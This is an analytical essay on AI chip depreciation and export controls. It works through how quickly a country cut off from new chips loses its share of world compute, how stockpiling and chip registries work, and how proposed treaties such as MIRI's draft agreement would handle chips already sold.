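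Zeoli accepts six years as a reasonable life for a chip but objects to spreading its cost evenly, because chips earn most of their money early. He prefers the sum-of-years-digits method. For a six-year life, accountants add the numbers 1 through 6 to get 21, then charge 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second, and so on down to 1/21 in the sixth. The table applies both methods to his H100 from 2023.

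| Year | Share of six-year earnings | Straight-line charge | Sum-of-years-digits charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 17% | 29% |
| 2 | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| 3 | 15% | 17% | 19% |
| 4 | 12% | 17% | 14% |
| 5 | 12% | 17% | 10% |
| 6 | 12% | 17% | 5% |

Zeoli thinks the second method tracks earnings closely throughout. In the first year it does so much better than the even charge he criticises, but it charges too much in the second year and too little in the sixth, because he expects rents to hold up in the later years. If rents keep rising as they did in 2026, the even charge could be about right after the first year. Lenders are more cautious than either method, and usually want loans against GPUs repaid within three to five years.

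### What depreciates quickly

Rajgopal distinguishes several ways of valuing a chip, of which replacement value best fits the evidence for rapid depreciation. This is what it would cost today to buy the same amount of computing. It can fall quickly while the chip runs as well as ever, because newer chips do the same work for less. Between the V100 and the B200, the work Nvidia's chips can do per watt doubled about every 2.7 years.

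Rents have also fallen, though less steadily. An A100's rent has halved about every three and a half years since 2020, much faster than tritium decays. But unlike a decaying stock of tritium, rents can rise again, as the H100's did in 2026 because demand for computing exceeded supply.

The evidence doesn't show that AI chips wear out quickly or soon stop being worth running. Well-kept chips fail at perhaps 1% a year, though the rate for heavily used H100s is quite uncertain, and nobody has yet published good figures for chips older than about seven years. A six-year-old A100 still earns roughly three times what it costs to run. Company accounts can't settle either question, because a chip's accounting life is the company's own forecast.

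Belfield can still make his argument from replacement value alone, because it requires old chips to fall behind new ones, which they do. But a government that cuts off a rival's chip supply should expect nearly all the chips the rival already has to still work five years later and to be worth the electricity they use.

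## How fast does a country cut off from new chips fall behind?

A country cut off from new chips keeps nearly all its old ones but falls behind countries that are still buying. How fast it falls behind depends much more on what those countries buy than on how many of its own chips fail.

### The holder's share of the world's chips

Chips differ in speed, so *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, counts them in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. An A100 counts as a little under a third, so a million H100-equivalents could be a million H100s or about 3.2 million A100s. The unit ignores differences in memory and networking, which matter more for some jobs than others.

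Suppose a holder has a stock *S* when its supply stops, and the world has a stock *W*. Each year a fraction *d* of the holder's chips fails, and the world's stock grows by a factor *G*. After *t* years,

holder's share = (*S*/*W*) × ((1 − *d*)/*G*)<sup>t</sup>

Suppose a country has 1 million H100-equivalents out of a world total of 10 million, roughly the world's stock in mid-2025. Its chips fail at 1% a year, about the rate for well-kept chips, and the world's stock doubles every year.

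| Years after the cut-off | Holder's working stock | World's stock | Holder's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 10 million | 10% |
| 1 | 990,000 | 20 million | 4.95% |
| 2 | 980,000 | 40 million | 2.45% |
| 3 | 970,000 | 80 million | 1.21% |

After three years, the country's share of compute has fallen from 10% to about 1.2%, although 97% of its chips still run. If none had failed, its share would be 1.25%.

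### How fast the world's stock is growing

The stock of AI chips has recently grown faster than doubling every year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, with perhaps 12 to 16 million of them running. The stock had tripled in a year.

The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a lower figure of 2.5 times a year, but this is growth in the flow, the computing power of chips sold each quarter. The flow grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI finds some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

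If annual additions keep growing at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate. The stock rose from about 6.7 million at the end of 2024 to 20 million a year later, an addition of 13.3 million. If the world adds 2.5 times as many in 2026, the stock will reach about 53 million, 2.7 times its 2025 level. If additions grow 2.5 times again in 2027, it will reach about 137 million, 2.6 times its 2026 level. A *G* between 2.5 and 3 therefore fits the latest data.

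The table shows the example country's share after three years at several growth rates, with either 1% or 9% of its chips failing each year. The 9% rate is widely quoted but probably overstates real failures.

| World's stock grows each year by | Share if 1% fail | Share if 9% fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| 2 times | 1.2% | 0.94% |
| 2.5 times | 0.62% | 0.48% |
| 3 times | 0.36% | 0.28% |

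If 9% of the chips fail each year, only 75% still run after three years. That is a serious loss for the owner, but it makes little difference to the country's share of the world's stock. With the world's stock growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, that share halves every nine months if 1% of the chips fail annually and every eight months if 9% do.

The same arithmetic explains why Epoch AI can ignore chip retirements in its estimates. When a stock grows 2.5 times a year, 84% of it is less than two years old, so losses among older chips barely change the total. In an earlier analysis of Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI found that older generations tended to make up less than half of Nvidia's total computing power about four years after their launch.

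Growth of 2.5 times a year would be hard to sustain. The computing power that a dollar buys has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, so buyers would have to spend about 68% more each year to keep up that growth. Epoch AI expects investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1% of the world's output. Three more years of 68% growth would take it to nearly $5 trillion. If spending stopped growing and only value for money improved, *G* would fall towards 1.5. The country would still lose more than two-thirds of its share in three years, but controls would work much more slowly.

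### What happens if everyone stops buying

If *G* is 1, the world's stock stays the same size because everyone else replaces the chips that break. The country cannot replace its own, so its share falls from 10% to 9.7% in three years. If all production stopped, its rivals would lose chips at the same rate and its share would stay at 10%.

Chips would then behave like plutonium under a fissile cut-off treaty. The fall in the earlier examples came entirely from other countries' growth.

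In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call for a halt of this kind, a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI that might have to last for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit that believes the present course of AI development will probably lead to human extinction.

A halt could not rely on chips ageing, so the regime in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) requires governments to find existing chips, gather all but the small clusters into monitored data centres, and send any new chips there too. Barnett thinks tracking new production would be considerably easier than tracking chips already sold. He also thinks that once chips have spread widely, governments might never regain control of them.

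Over decades, physical failure would start to matter. If 1% of chips failed each year, half of a frozen stock would still work after 69 years. At 9%, half would fail in a little over seven years, faster than tritium decays. Even then, developers could make up the loss by learning to do the same work with 10% less compute each year.

### What better software does for a fixed stock

Developers have in fact been improving their methods far faster than that. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how such gains spread. They treat training as two conversions. Money buys a number of operations, and the operations produce a model with some level of performance:

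*p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*))

Here *i* is the money spent, *f*<sub>h</sub> converts it into operations at current hardware prices, and *f*<sub>a</sub> converts operations into performance using the best available algorithms. Both conversions improve over time.

Pilz and colleagues describe an access effect, in which a given performance costs less each year and more people can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They also describe a performance effect, in which the same money buys a better model. The largest investors benefit from this too, so they stay ahead and usually discover new capabilities first, while everyone else gains the older ones.

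A country cut off from new chips gets only part of this improvement. It can still adopt better algorithms, but the number of operations it can run is fixed or slowly falling.

The usual estimate of software progress is threefold a year. It comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which compared 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. At threefold a year, the example country's chips could do 3<sup>3</sup> × 0.97, or about 26 times, as much after three years as at the cut-off. Researchers call this effective compute, the number of operations needed to get the same result with the old methods.

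Newer estimates are higher and vary more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He includes the training that developers do after the main run, which older estimates mostly missed. He acknowledges that the evidence is weak. A critic argued that one of Ho's earlier papers might have overstated progress by a factor of up to nine.

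MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate in the range for how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. It finds the models that reached each level of a capability index with the least training compute, then averages the resulting trends using subjective weights. A few unusual models could therefore move the result a lot.

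Suppose a country's largest training runs match its rivals' at the cut-off. The compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Combined with threefold annual software progress, this means rivals' effective compute grows 15-fold a year and reaches 26 times its starting level after 1.2 years. The country takes three years to reach that level, so by then it is 1.8 years behind.

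| Software gain each year | Effective compute of the fixed stock after three years | Years behind rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times | 11 times the start | 2.0 |
| 3 times | 26 times | 1.8 |
| 10 times | 970 times | 1.2 |
| 60 times | 210,000 times | 0.9 |

The country has lost at least nine-tenths of its share of the world's chips, but it is only one or two years behind in what it can train. The gap grows by about seven months for each year of the cut-off at threefold progress, and by five months at tenfold. Rivals' training runs will probably stop growing so fast, because they can't take a rising share of the world's chips forever, and the gap would then grow more slowly.

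The table assumes that the country can use the same methods as its rivals, which is the weakest part of the calculation. Pilz and colleagues note that the largest companies may keep their best methods to themselves. Ho thinks much of the measured progress comes from better training data. Some developers use distillation, which means training new models on the output of stronger ones. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. A country with access to its rivals' models could use distillation to catch up with less compute, but catching up would be much harder without that access.

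Some improvements also help only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that in small training runs, a decade of innovations gave much less than the 22,000-fold gain that others had measured. At 10<sup>16</sup> operations the gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's Law over the same period. Most of the progress came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and its advantage over older designs grows with the size of the run. In his review of the work, Ho extends the results to 10<sup>23</sup> operations and gets a gain of about 2.2 times a year, the lowest row in the table. That scale is far beyond the experiments, which stopped at 10<sup>18</sup>.

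A country with a million H100s already works at a large enough scale to use today's methods fully. But it would gain little from a future method that pays off only in runs too large for its chips. The 26-fold figure could therefore be too high or too low.

Software progress also makes a worldwide halt less like a plutonium cut-off. If the plutonium needed for a warhead fell by two-thirds every year, as the compute needed for a given model does when software efficiency triples annually, a warhead that needed 4 kilograms at the cut-off would need about 150 grams three years later, and a frozen stock would be enough for more warheads every year. This is why Barnett thinks a halt lasting more than a few months would also need restrictions on AI research.

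### What an old cluster can still train

The output of a training cluster is easy to work out. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. So 100,000 H100s running for 100 days deliver

100,000 × 100 × 86,400 × 0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

The age of the chips appears nowhere in this. If 3% of them had failed, the run would take 103 days.

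That is about 17 times the compute that went into GPT-4, and not far below the roughly 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model of late 2024, used 2.8 million H800 chip-hours in its final training run, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. H800s are as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly. At that rate, 100,000 H800s would finish the run in 28 hours, although DeepSeek also needed compute for earlier experiments.

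In September 2024 the largest known AI data centre was Colossus 1 in Memphis, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. By November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2, with 1.5 million. An owner who had bought the largest cluster in 2024 and nothing since would have had a fifteenth of the leader's capacity by then, but could still have trained everything it could train before.

Hardware turnover therefore limits a country that is dangerous only if it keeps pace with its rivals. It does little to limit one that becomes dangerous once it reaches a fixed level of capability, because old chips can still do what they did before and better software lets them do more.

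Regulators face the same choice when they set compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which 100,000 H100s would pass in under three days. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, objects that this threshold is fixed while frontier training compute doubles about every six months, and cites a recommendation to raise it to 10<sup>26</sup>. Raising it would make sense if the aim is to pick out the leading models. Barnett wants thresholds to come down over time because developers will need fewer operations to reach a dangerous capability, which seems right if the aim is to prevent a particular harm.

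### Why the share may be what counts

The best reason to care about a country's share is that states often use AI against each other. Pilz and colleagues note that when AI systems compete directly, as in financial trading, a small lead can bring a disproportionate reward. A country whose cyber-attack tools are 18 months old may fail against defenders whose newer models have already found and fixed the flaws. Those in the lead also tend to see dangerous capabilities first, which gives them time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues warn that the extra time may not help much in biotechnology, where attack may be far easier than defence.

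A country's share of the world's compute matters more as more compute is used to run models. A model is trained once, but each extra copy can do extra work, so the number of chips limits how much AI labour a country has. Suppose one copy needs eight H100s. At the cut-off, the example country could run 125,000 copies and the rest of the world 1.1 million. Three years later, if the world's stock doubled each year, the country could run 121,000 and the rest of the world 9.9 million. Running a model for longer on each problem can also improve its answers, so a chip shortage affects both the quality and the amount of a country's AI work.

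Old chips may also be worse at running AI agents than their speed suggests, because agents carry out long tasks with many steps, which depend heavily on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If agent capacity kept growing at that rate for three years, a country that began with 10% of it and got no new chips would end with about 0.1%. Demand is rising too, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* forecasts a shortage that would raise the price of the best models. A country with a fixed stock of chips would probably be affected first.

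### Why a fixed capability may matter more

The share hardly matters for other dangers. If a model can help someone design a biological weapon, it makes little difference that a rival's model is better. A finished model runs on a small cluster, so both the million chips in the example and the 970,000 left after three years are far more than a single harmful project would need.

A cut-off country might not have to train its own models, because it could download open-weight ones. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In cyber-security the gap was six to seven months in October. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that open models small enough for one consumer GPU lagged the frontier by a year or less. Old data-centre chips can run these small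 models easily. If developers stopped releasing open models, the country would have to rely on its own training.

Software progress also helps smaller holders of chips. If training a model with a given capability takes 100,000 H100s today, it would take only 1,000 in a little over four years if software improves threefold a year, or in two years if it improves tenfold a year. Many more countries and companies own 1,000 chips than 100,000, and officials would find it harder to keep track of them.

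Running models also gets more efficient. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates the gain at about threefold a year for open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that this rate is close to the rate for training. After three years, a fixed stock of chips could therefore do about 26 times as much work at today's quality. Users may want better models by then, but a government worried about a particular misuse should assume that the country will have more capacity for it each year.

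A country's falling share of compute may exaggerate its loss in performance. A policy brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) argues that each extra dollar of training compute buys less improvement, so models with modest budgets will eventually approach the best. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain. The rest of the world has 9 times as much compute as the example country at the cut-off and 81 times as much three years later. The rest of the world's lead then grows from about one such gain to about two, while the country's share falls to an eighth of what it was. But models with modest budgets have not clearly been catching up. The gap between open-weight and closed models widened slightly between October 2025 and mid-2026, and a modest difference in test scores may decide whether a model can do a job at all.

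Automated AI research is the hardest case to judge. Barnett worries that a model able to do such research could improve algorithms quickly just by running, with no new chips or large training runs. A country with a frozen stock of chips might reach that point a year or two after its rivals, and its ageing chips would not prevent this. The number of chips would then matter again, because more copies of the model can try more ideas and test them on more chips. The coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use already consume a lot of compute, and in October 2026 Epoch AI found that spending on them had been doubling about every month. A country with an eightieth of its rivals' chips could start automating its research, but it would probably make much slower progress.

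## What does turnover give those who control the supply of new chips?

A country that loses its supply of new chips falls behind because other countries keep buying. This growth in the world's computing power could also help the governments that control the supply. When a buyer needs more chips, they can refuse the sale or attach conditions to it. If they require a safety feature in new chips, it should soon reach most of the world's computing power. Chips that go missing should also matter less each year.

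### Refusing a buyer who has to come back

An AI company that wants to keep up has to go on buying chips, whereas a state that has all the plutonium it wants no longer needs its supplier. Belfield would use this dependence to reward good conduct as well as to punish bad, since members of his proposed Secure Chips Agreement could resume sales to a state that came into compliance.

As Belfield points out, American controls withhold advanced chips from China without setting a safety standard it could meet to get them back. They can therefore show whether denying a country chips holds it back, but not whether it makes a government behave differently. Shavit suggested in 2023 that the United States and China might agree on permitted uses of the chips and check that Chinese companies kept to them, so that the United States could relax its controls.

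Repeat buying has at least let the United States close gaps in its rules. In October 2022 it barred sales of the A100 to China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly, and the United States barred those a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, with about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 by the China newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025.

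Each new export rule stopped only later sales. Chinese companies kept the about 116,000 H800s they had already bought. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on this type of chip.

### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents of computing power, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second estimate, based on the computing power that Chinese models need, is nearly the same.

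| Source | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign firms | 460,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |

That is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share at just over 5% and says it has fallen over time, but leaves out smuggled and rented chips. The two estimates are fairly consistent, since ChinaTalk's figures for legal purchases and Huawei's chips come to 5.8% of the world total. Epoch AI also estimated that China had 15% of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025, but that figure counts clusters by location, so the two Epoch AI figures don't show a fall from 15% to 5%.

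About 63,000 of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 2%, were legal purchases from before October 2022. Nearly all the rest seems to have come after the first controls. In a market growing this fast, the chips that get through after controls begin will soon provide more compute than those the buyer already had. Stopping leaks therefore matters far more than the size of a country's initial stock.

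### How far Chinese models trail

If China had received no new chips since October 2022, its models would now be about 20 to 28 months behind at the rates in the fixed-stock example. Evaluators report much smaller gaps. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* describes tests in April 2026 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report with an even smaller gap.

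In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one set of tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). According to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), the model "all but erased" the American lead. But when CAISI and its British counterpart had K3 attack a simulated corporate network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5.

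Moonshot's Kimi K3 is weaker evidence against controls than it looks. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms, and had used more GB300s in Thailand. He also alleged that it trained the model on the output of Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). If Kratsios is right, the company caught up partly by acquiring new American chips, so its success shows that the controls leaked, not that a developer can do without such chips.

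The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres is a more direct test of this, because it targets the largest source in ChinaTalk's table. It also works faster than a ban on sales. A company that rents its chips has no old ones of its own that it could keep using, so the supplier doesn't have to wait for them to age.

People familiar with Moonshot expect the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). On average, a company's latest model is three months old if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every year. The forecast therefore implies about three more months of delay, if each model is as good as it would otherwise have been on its release date.

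This is a prediction by unnamed people, made a week after the rule took effect, and it assumes that Moonshot loses its access entirely. The chip rule also came while American companies were blocking distillation more effectively. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. One of The Business Times' sources partly blamed the defences against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. If Chinese models fall further behind next year, it will be hard to tell how much of the change came from chips.

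Others are also pessimistic about China's prospects. Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports that the gap may reach nine months. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* attributes the threat to both the U.S. government and American AI companies. A nine-month gap would be less than half the gap that the fixed-stock arithmetic gives for four years without new chips.

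### Does refusal speed up Chinese production?

Critics of the controls argue that refusing to sell chips to China makes it learn to do without them. Some evidence supports this. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power within the previous year, because official Nvidia exports had paused after the United States tightened its rules on the H20.

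By ChinaTalk's count, China had acquired about 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of its faster 910Cs since early 2024, together equal to about 700,000 H100s. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon, Hygon and smaller firms had added about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Together, chips from Chinese companies provided about half of the computing power in the country, not counting what Chinese companies rent abroad.

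But the Chinese total of 904,000 H100-equivalents equals only 25 days of the world's purchases in 2025. The total may also be too high, since ChinaTalk and Epoch AI doubt that Chinese chips reach their rated speeds in practice. Chinese companies' share of the world's compute, measured by ownership, fell even while Huawei was growing.

Home production limits how far suppliers can reduce a country's share of the world's chips by refusing to sell to it. Suppose a country starts with 10% of the world's chips, loses all its imports and makes 4% of the world's new chips itself. If the world's stock grows 2.5 times a year and no chips fail, the country's share falls to about 4.4% after three years and then settles near 4%. Turnover erases the advantage of its old stock, but the country keeps the share its own factories supply. Over the long run, suppliers have to keep that 4% from rising, which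 depends on controlling chip-making equipment as well as chips. Belfield thought in 2024 that Chinese self-sufficiency was years if not decades away.

Weakening a buyer also conflicts with keeping leverage over it. A supplier can threaten to withhold only chips it would otherwise sell, and a Chinese company that has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips has less to lose if Nvidia stops selling to it. Selling some chips keeps customers coming back, but it also gives them more compute. American policy has moved between the two aims without settling on either. Nvidia was preparing to export the H200 to China in April 2026, according to Epoch AI, although ChinaTalk described the orders as in regulatory limbo.

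### How fast a required feature spreads

Governments could also require chip makers to build enforcement features into new chips. Belfield lists several. One would verify a chip's rough location by timing its reply to a coded message. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the sender. Another would make a chip slow down or stop unless it kept receiving signed approvals, so the authorities could disable a smuggled batch remotely.

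Suppose such a rule starts today, sales double every year and nobody retires a chip. The total stock then doubles every year too. Chips from before the rule make up half of it after one year, a quarter after two and an eighth after three, when 87.5% of the world's computing power has the feature. After *T* years their share is 1/2<sup>*T*</sup>, or 1/*g*<sup>*T*</sup> if the stock grows by a factor of *g* each year.

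| Years after the rule | Share with the feature if stock grows 1.5 times a year | 2 times | 2.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 56% | 75% | 84% |
| 3 | 70% | 87.5% | 94% |
| 5 | 87% | 97% | 99% |

Doubling is a cautious assumption for now, since Epoch AI estimates that the world installed 2.7 times as much new compute in 2025 as in 2024. The feature would probably reach the largest training runs sooner than the table suggests, because companies build their largest clusters mostly from new chips.

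However, in every column of the table, the world still has nearly all of the 20 million H100-equivalents it had bought when the rule began. That is enough for 200 clusters of 100,000, each of which could train GPT-4 in under a week. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI rejects the argument that new chips will soon overwhelm old ones. MIRI's researchers think the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total.

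The rule also couldn't realistically start today. The notes to MIRI's draft cite an estimate that fully secure features would take two to five years to develop, though weaker ones might be ready in months, and that it might take about four years to get secure new chips into use. If the stock kept doubling in the meantime, the world would have 320 million H100-equivalents without the feature when the rule took effect, instead of 20 million. Rapid turnover helps a government that has its rule ready, but with the stock growing this fast, each year of delay adds more chips without the feature than the year before.

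Some old chips could get the feature later. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a secure second processor that inspectors could attach to an existing chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years. MIRI also thinks retrofitting could take one or two years, provided governments already know where the chips are. An owner who wants to avoid the rule can hide the chip or refuse to update its software, so retrofitting works best with owners who cooperate.

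### When missing chips stop mattering

Shavit's inspection scheme needs a directory of who owns each AI chip, and assurance that nobody has a secret stockpile of unlisted chips. He thinks monitors could work out total production fairly easily, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. The directory would record who held each chip from the factory on, and the last recorded holder would be responsible for any that disappeared.

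Chips are easier to account for than plutonium, because each has an identity number and inspectors can check whether it is in its rack. They can also check a sample instead of every chip. If 1% of the chips that a large data centre had declared were missing, checking 300 at random would reveal at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. Belfield also expects random audits to be enough to catch diversion.

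The authorities will still lose track of some chips. Suppose they lose track of 100,000 H100-equivalents when the world has 20 million, and the world's stock doubles every year. The table compares a single loss with a leak that continues at the same rate.

| Years later | World's stock | Missing after a single loss | Missing if the leak continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 million | 100,000 (0.5%) | 100,000 (0.5%) |
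| 1 | 40 million | 100,000 (0.25%) | 200,000 (0.5%) |
| 2 | 80 million | 100,000 (0.13%) | 400,000 (0.5%) |
| 3 | 160 million | 100,000 (0.06%) | 800,000 (0.5%) |

A single loss of chips matters less over time, whereas the plutonium unaccounted for in America's records would make the same number of warheads however much plutonium other countries produced.

Smuggling to China looks more like a continuing leak, which grows with the market. ChinaTalk's middle estimates are 140,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in 2024 and 312,000 in 2025, or roughly 2.8% and 2.3% of the new compute the world acquired in those years. ChinaTalk raised the 2025 figure from 240,000 after news broke of an alleged plot by executives at Supermicro, a server maker, to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the total through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a middle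 estimate of 660,000. The gap between the low and high estimates is 13 times the capacity of the world's largest known AI data centre in September 2024.

Even a single lost batch of chips matters less over time only relative to the world's total stock, and only while the world keeps buying chips. The batch can do as much as before, so a government that fears one particular capability still has to worry about it.

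### How treaty proposals treat chips already sold

In Shavit's scheme, inspectors can't be sure of detecting training runs small enough to be done on unmonitored older chips. Belfield would begin with new sales and transfers, and thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start a registry: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Governments could begin either scheme before finding the old chips.

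Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors count the existing chips in declared data centres and install cameras to make sure none are removed. For new chips, monitoring could begin at the factory. Counting the old stock would then be a large job that governments do once, followed by routine surveillance. A country could still conceal some chips before the first count.

MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 has the most detailed rules, which cover any group of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to find all such groups on its territory, move them into declared facilities if necessary, and submit a register of their locations, types and identity numbers. Countries would have to update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Companies could keep their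 chips and continue running existing models under supervision.

Under the draft, a broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction. Owners could not sell parts from it without permission, and governments might buy broken chips to keep anyone from repairing them. MIRI evidently does not expect age or failure alone to remove chips from circulation.

MIRI thinks governments could easily find clusters of 100,000 chips, and probably those of 10,000, from satellite images, electricity use and sales records. It is unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expects those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. By its own estimate, then, its limit of 16 chips would be hard to enforce.

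Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, explained in August 2026 why chips already sold are harder to track than new ones. A few factories make nearly all new chips, while smuggled chips may leave no formal records. Governments might also refuse to let inspectors into military data centres, or build up hidden stocks before a ban. He thinks enough untracked chips could undermine a ban even if governments were watching most of the world's compute.

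### Why MIRI is stricter about factories than chips

The draft would approve chip sales between members by default, but a sale of chip-making equipment would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, initially the United States and China. MIRI worries that a country might join, build its own chip industry and then withdraw. It worries less about chip sales, on the grounds that chips last only a few years.

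The evidence on how long chips work weakens that reason, and so does the draft, which also restricts research into faster or more efficient chips and better ways of making them. If those restrictions worked, existing chips would stop falling behind newer models, and a member that withdrew after eight years would have chips almost as good as anyone's. At a 1% annual failure rate, 92% of them would still work.

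The distinction between chips and factories makes sense even if chips are long-lived, because imported chips would sit in monitored buildings where inspectors could count them, whereas a factory would let a departing member keep adding to its stock.

The draft would also let the Executive Council cap annual production at enough to replace ageing chips and allow modest growth. Replacing 1% of a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents takes 200,000 a year, and replacing 9% takes 1.8 million. The world added about 13.3 million in 2025, so a cap at the replacement level would cut production by 86% to 98%. Chip makers would presumably resist this strongly. Because the range of replacement rates is so wide, governments could also exaggerate their failure rates and hoard the extra chips, which may be another reason to make them account for every broken chip.

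### A government reserve of chips

A government might want its own reserve of chips as insurance against a ban or a cut-off. An international agency could also hold one to reassure countries that depend on foreign suppliers. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a similar reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members whose normal supply of reactor fuel fails. The uranium keeps for decades, so the agency can store it until a member needs it.

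A chip reserve would lose value much faster than a tritium reserve. Suppose a government buys 100,000 B200s for $60,000 each, including their share of servers and networking, or $6 billion in total. If the computing power that a dollar buys keeps rising by 49% a year, the same capacity would cost $1.8 billion three years later. After five years, the reserve would have lost 86% of its replacement value. America's five-year tritium reserve would lose about 25% of its tritium to decay in the same time.

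Keeping the reserve at a constant share of the world's compute would cost far more. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, the government would have to spend another $6 billion in the first year and about $10 billion in the second. It could recover some of the money by renting the chips out while keeping the right to take them back in an emergency. Prices can also move in its favour for a while, as they did in 2026.

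The reserve would be a better investment if the government wanted it for a fixed job, such as keeping hospitals' and power companies' existing AI systems running during a cut-off. Nearly all the chips would still work after five years, and they could do that job as well as when they were new.

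## How much time can stockpiling buy?

Chips lose replacement value too quickly to be a good long-term reserve, but Chinese companies have still bought Nvidia chips, memory and chipmaking machines ahead of several rounds of American controls since 2023. They expected that afterwards they would have to pay far more or be unable to buy them at all.

Chinese buyers usually had time to stockpile. Newspapers report on export rules months before governments publish them, and a rule often takes effect weeks after publication. According to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from SemiAnalysis, the United States also routinely exempts Japanese and Dutch companies from its rules on chipmaking equipment, because their own governments are supposed to control them. Those governments often match the American rules six months later or never, and Chinese factories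 use the gap to order years' worth of machines.

Rumours of a ban can start a rush to buy chips. In July 2023, as reports of a ban on the A800 spread, a dealer said that nobody wanted to sell and that prices had risen 20% to 30% in about a week (Li, 2023). Large buyers were then paying a little over 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) for an A800. By the end of the month, some distributors were asking 250,000 yuan or more for an A800 or H800.

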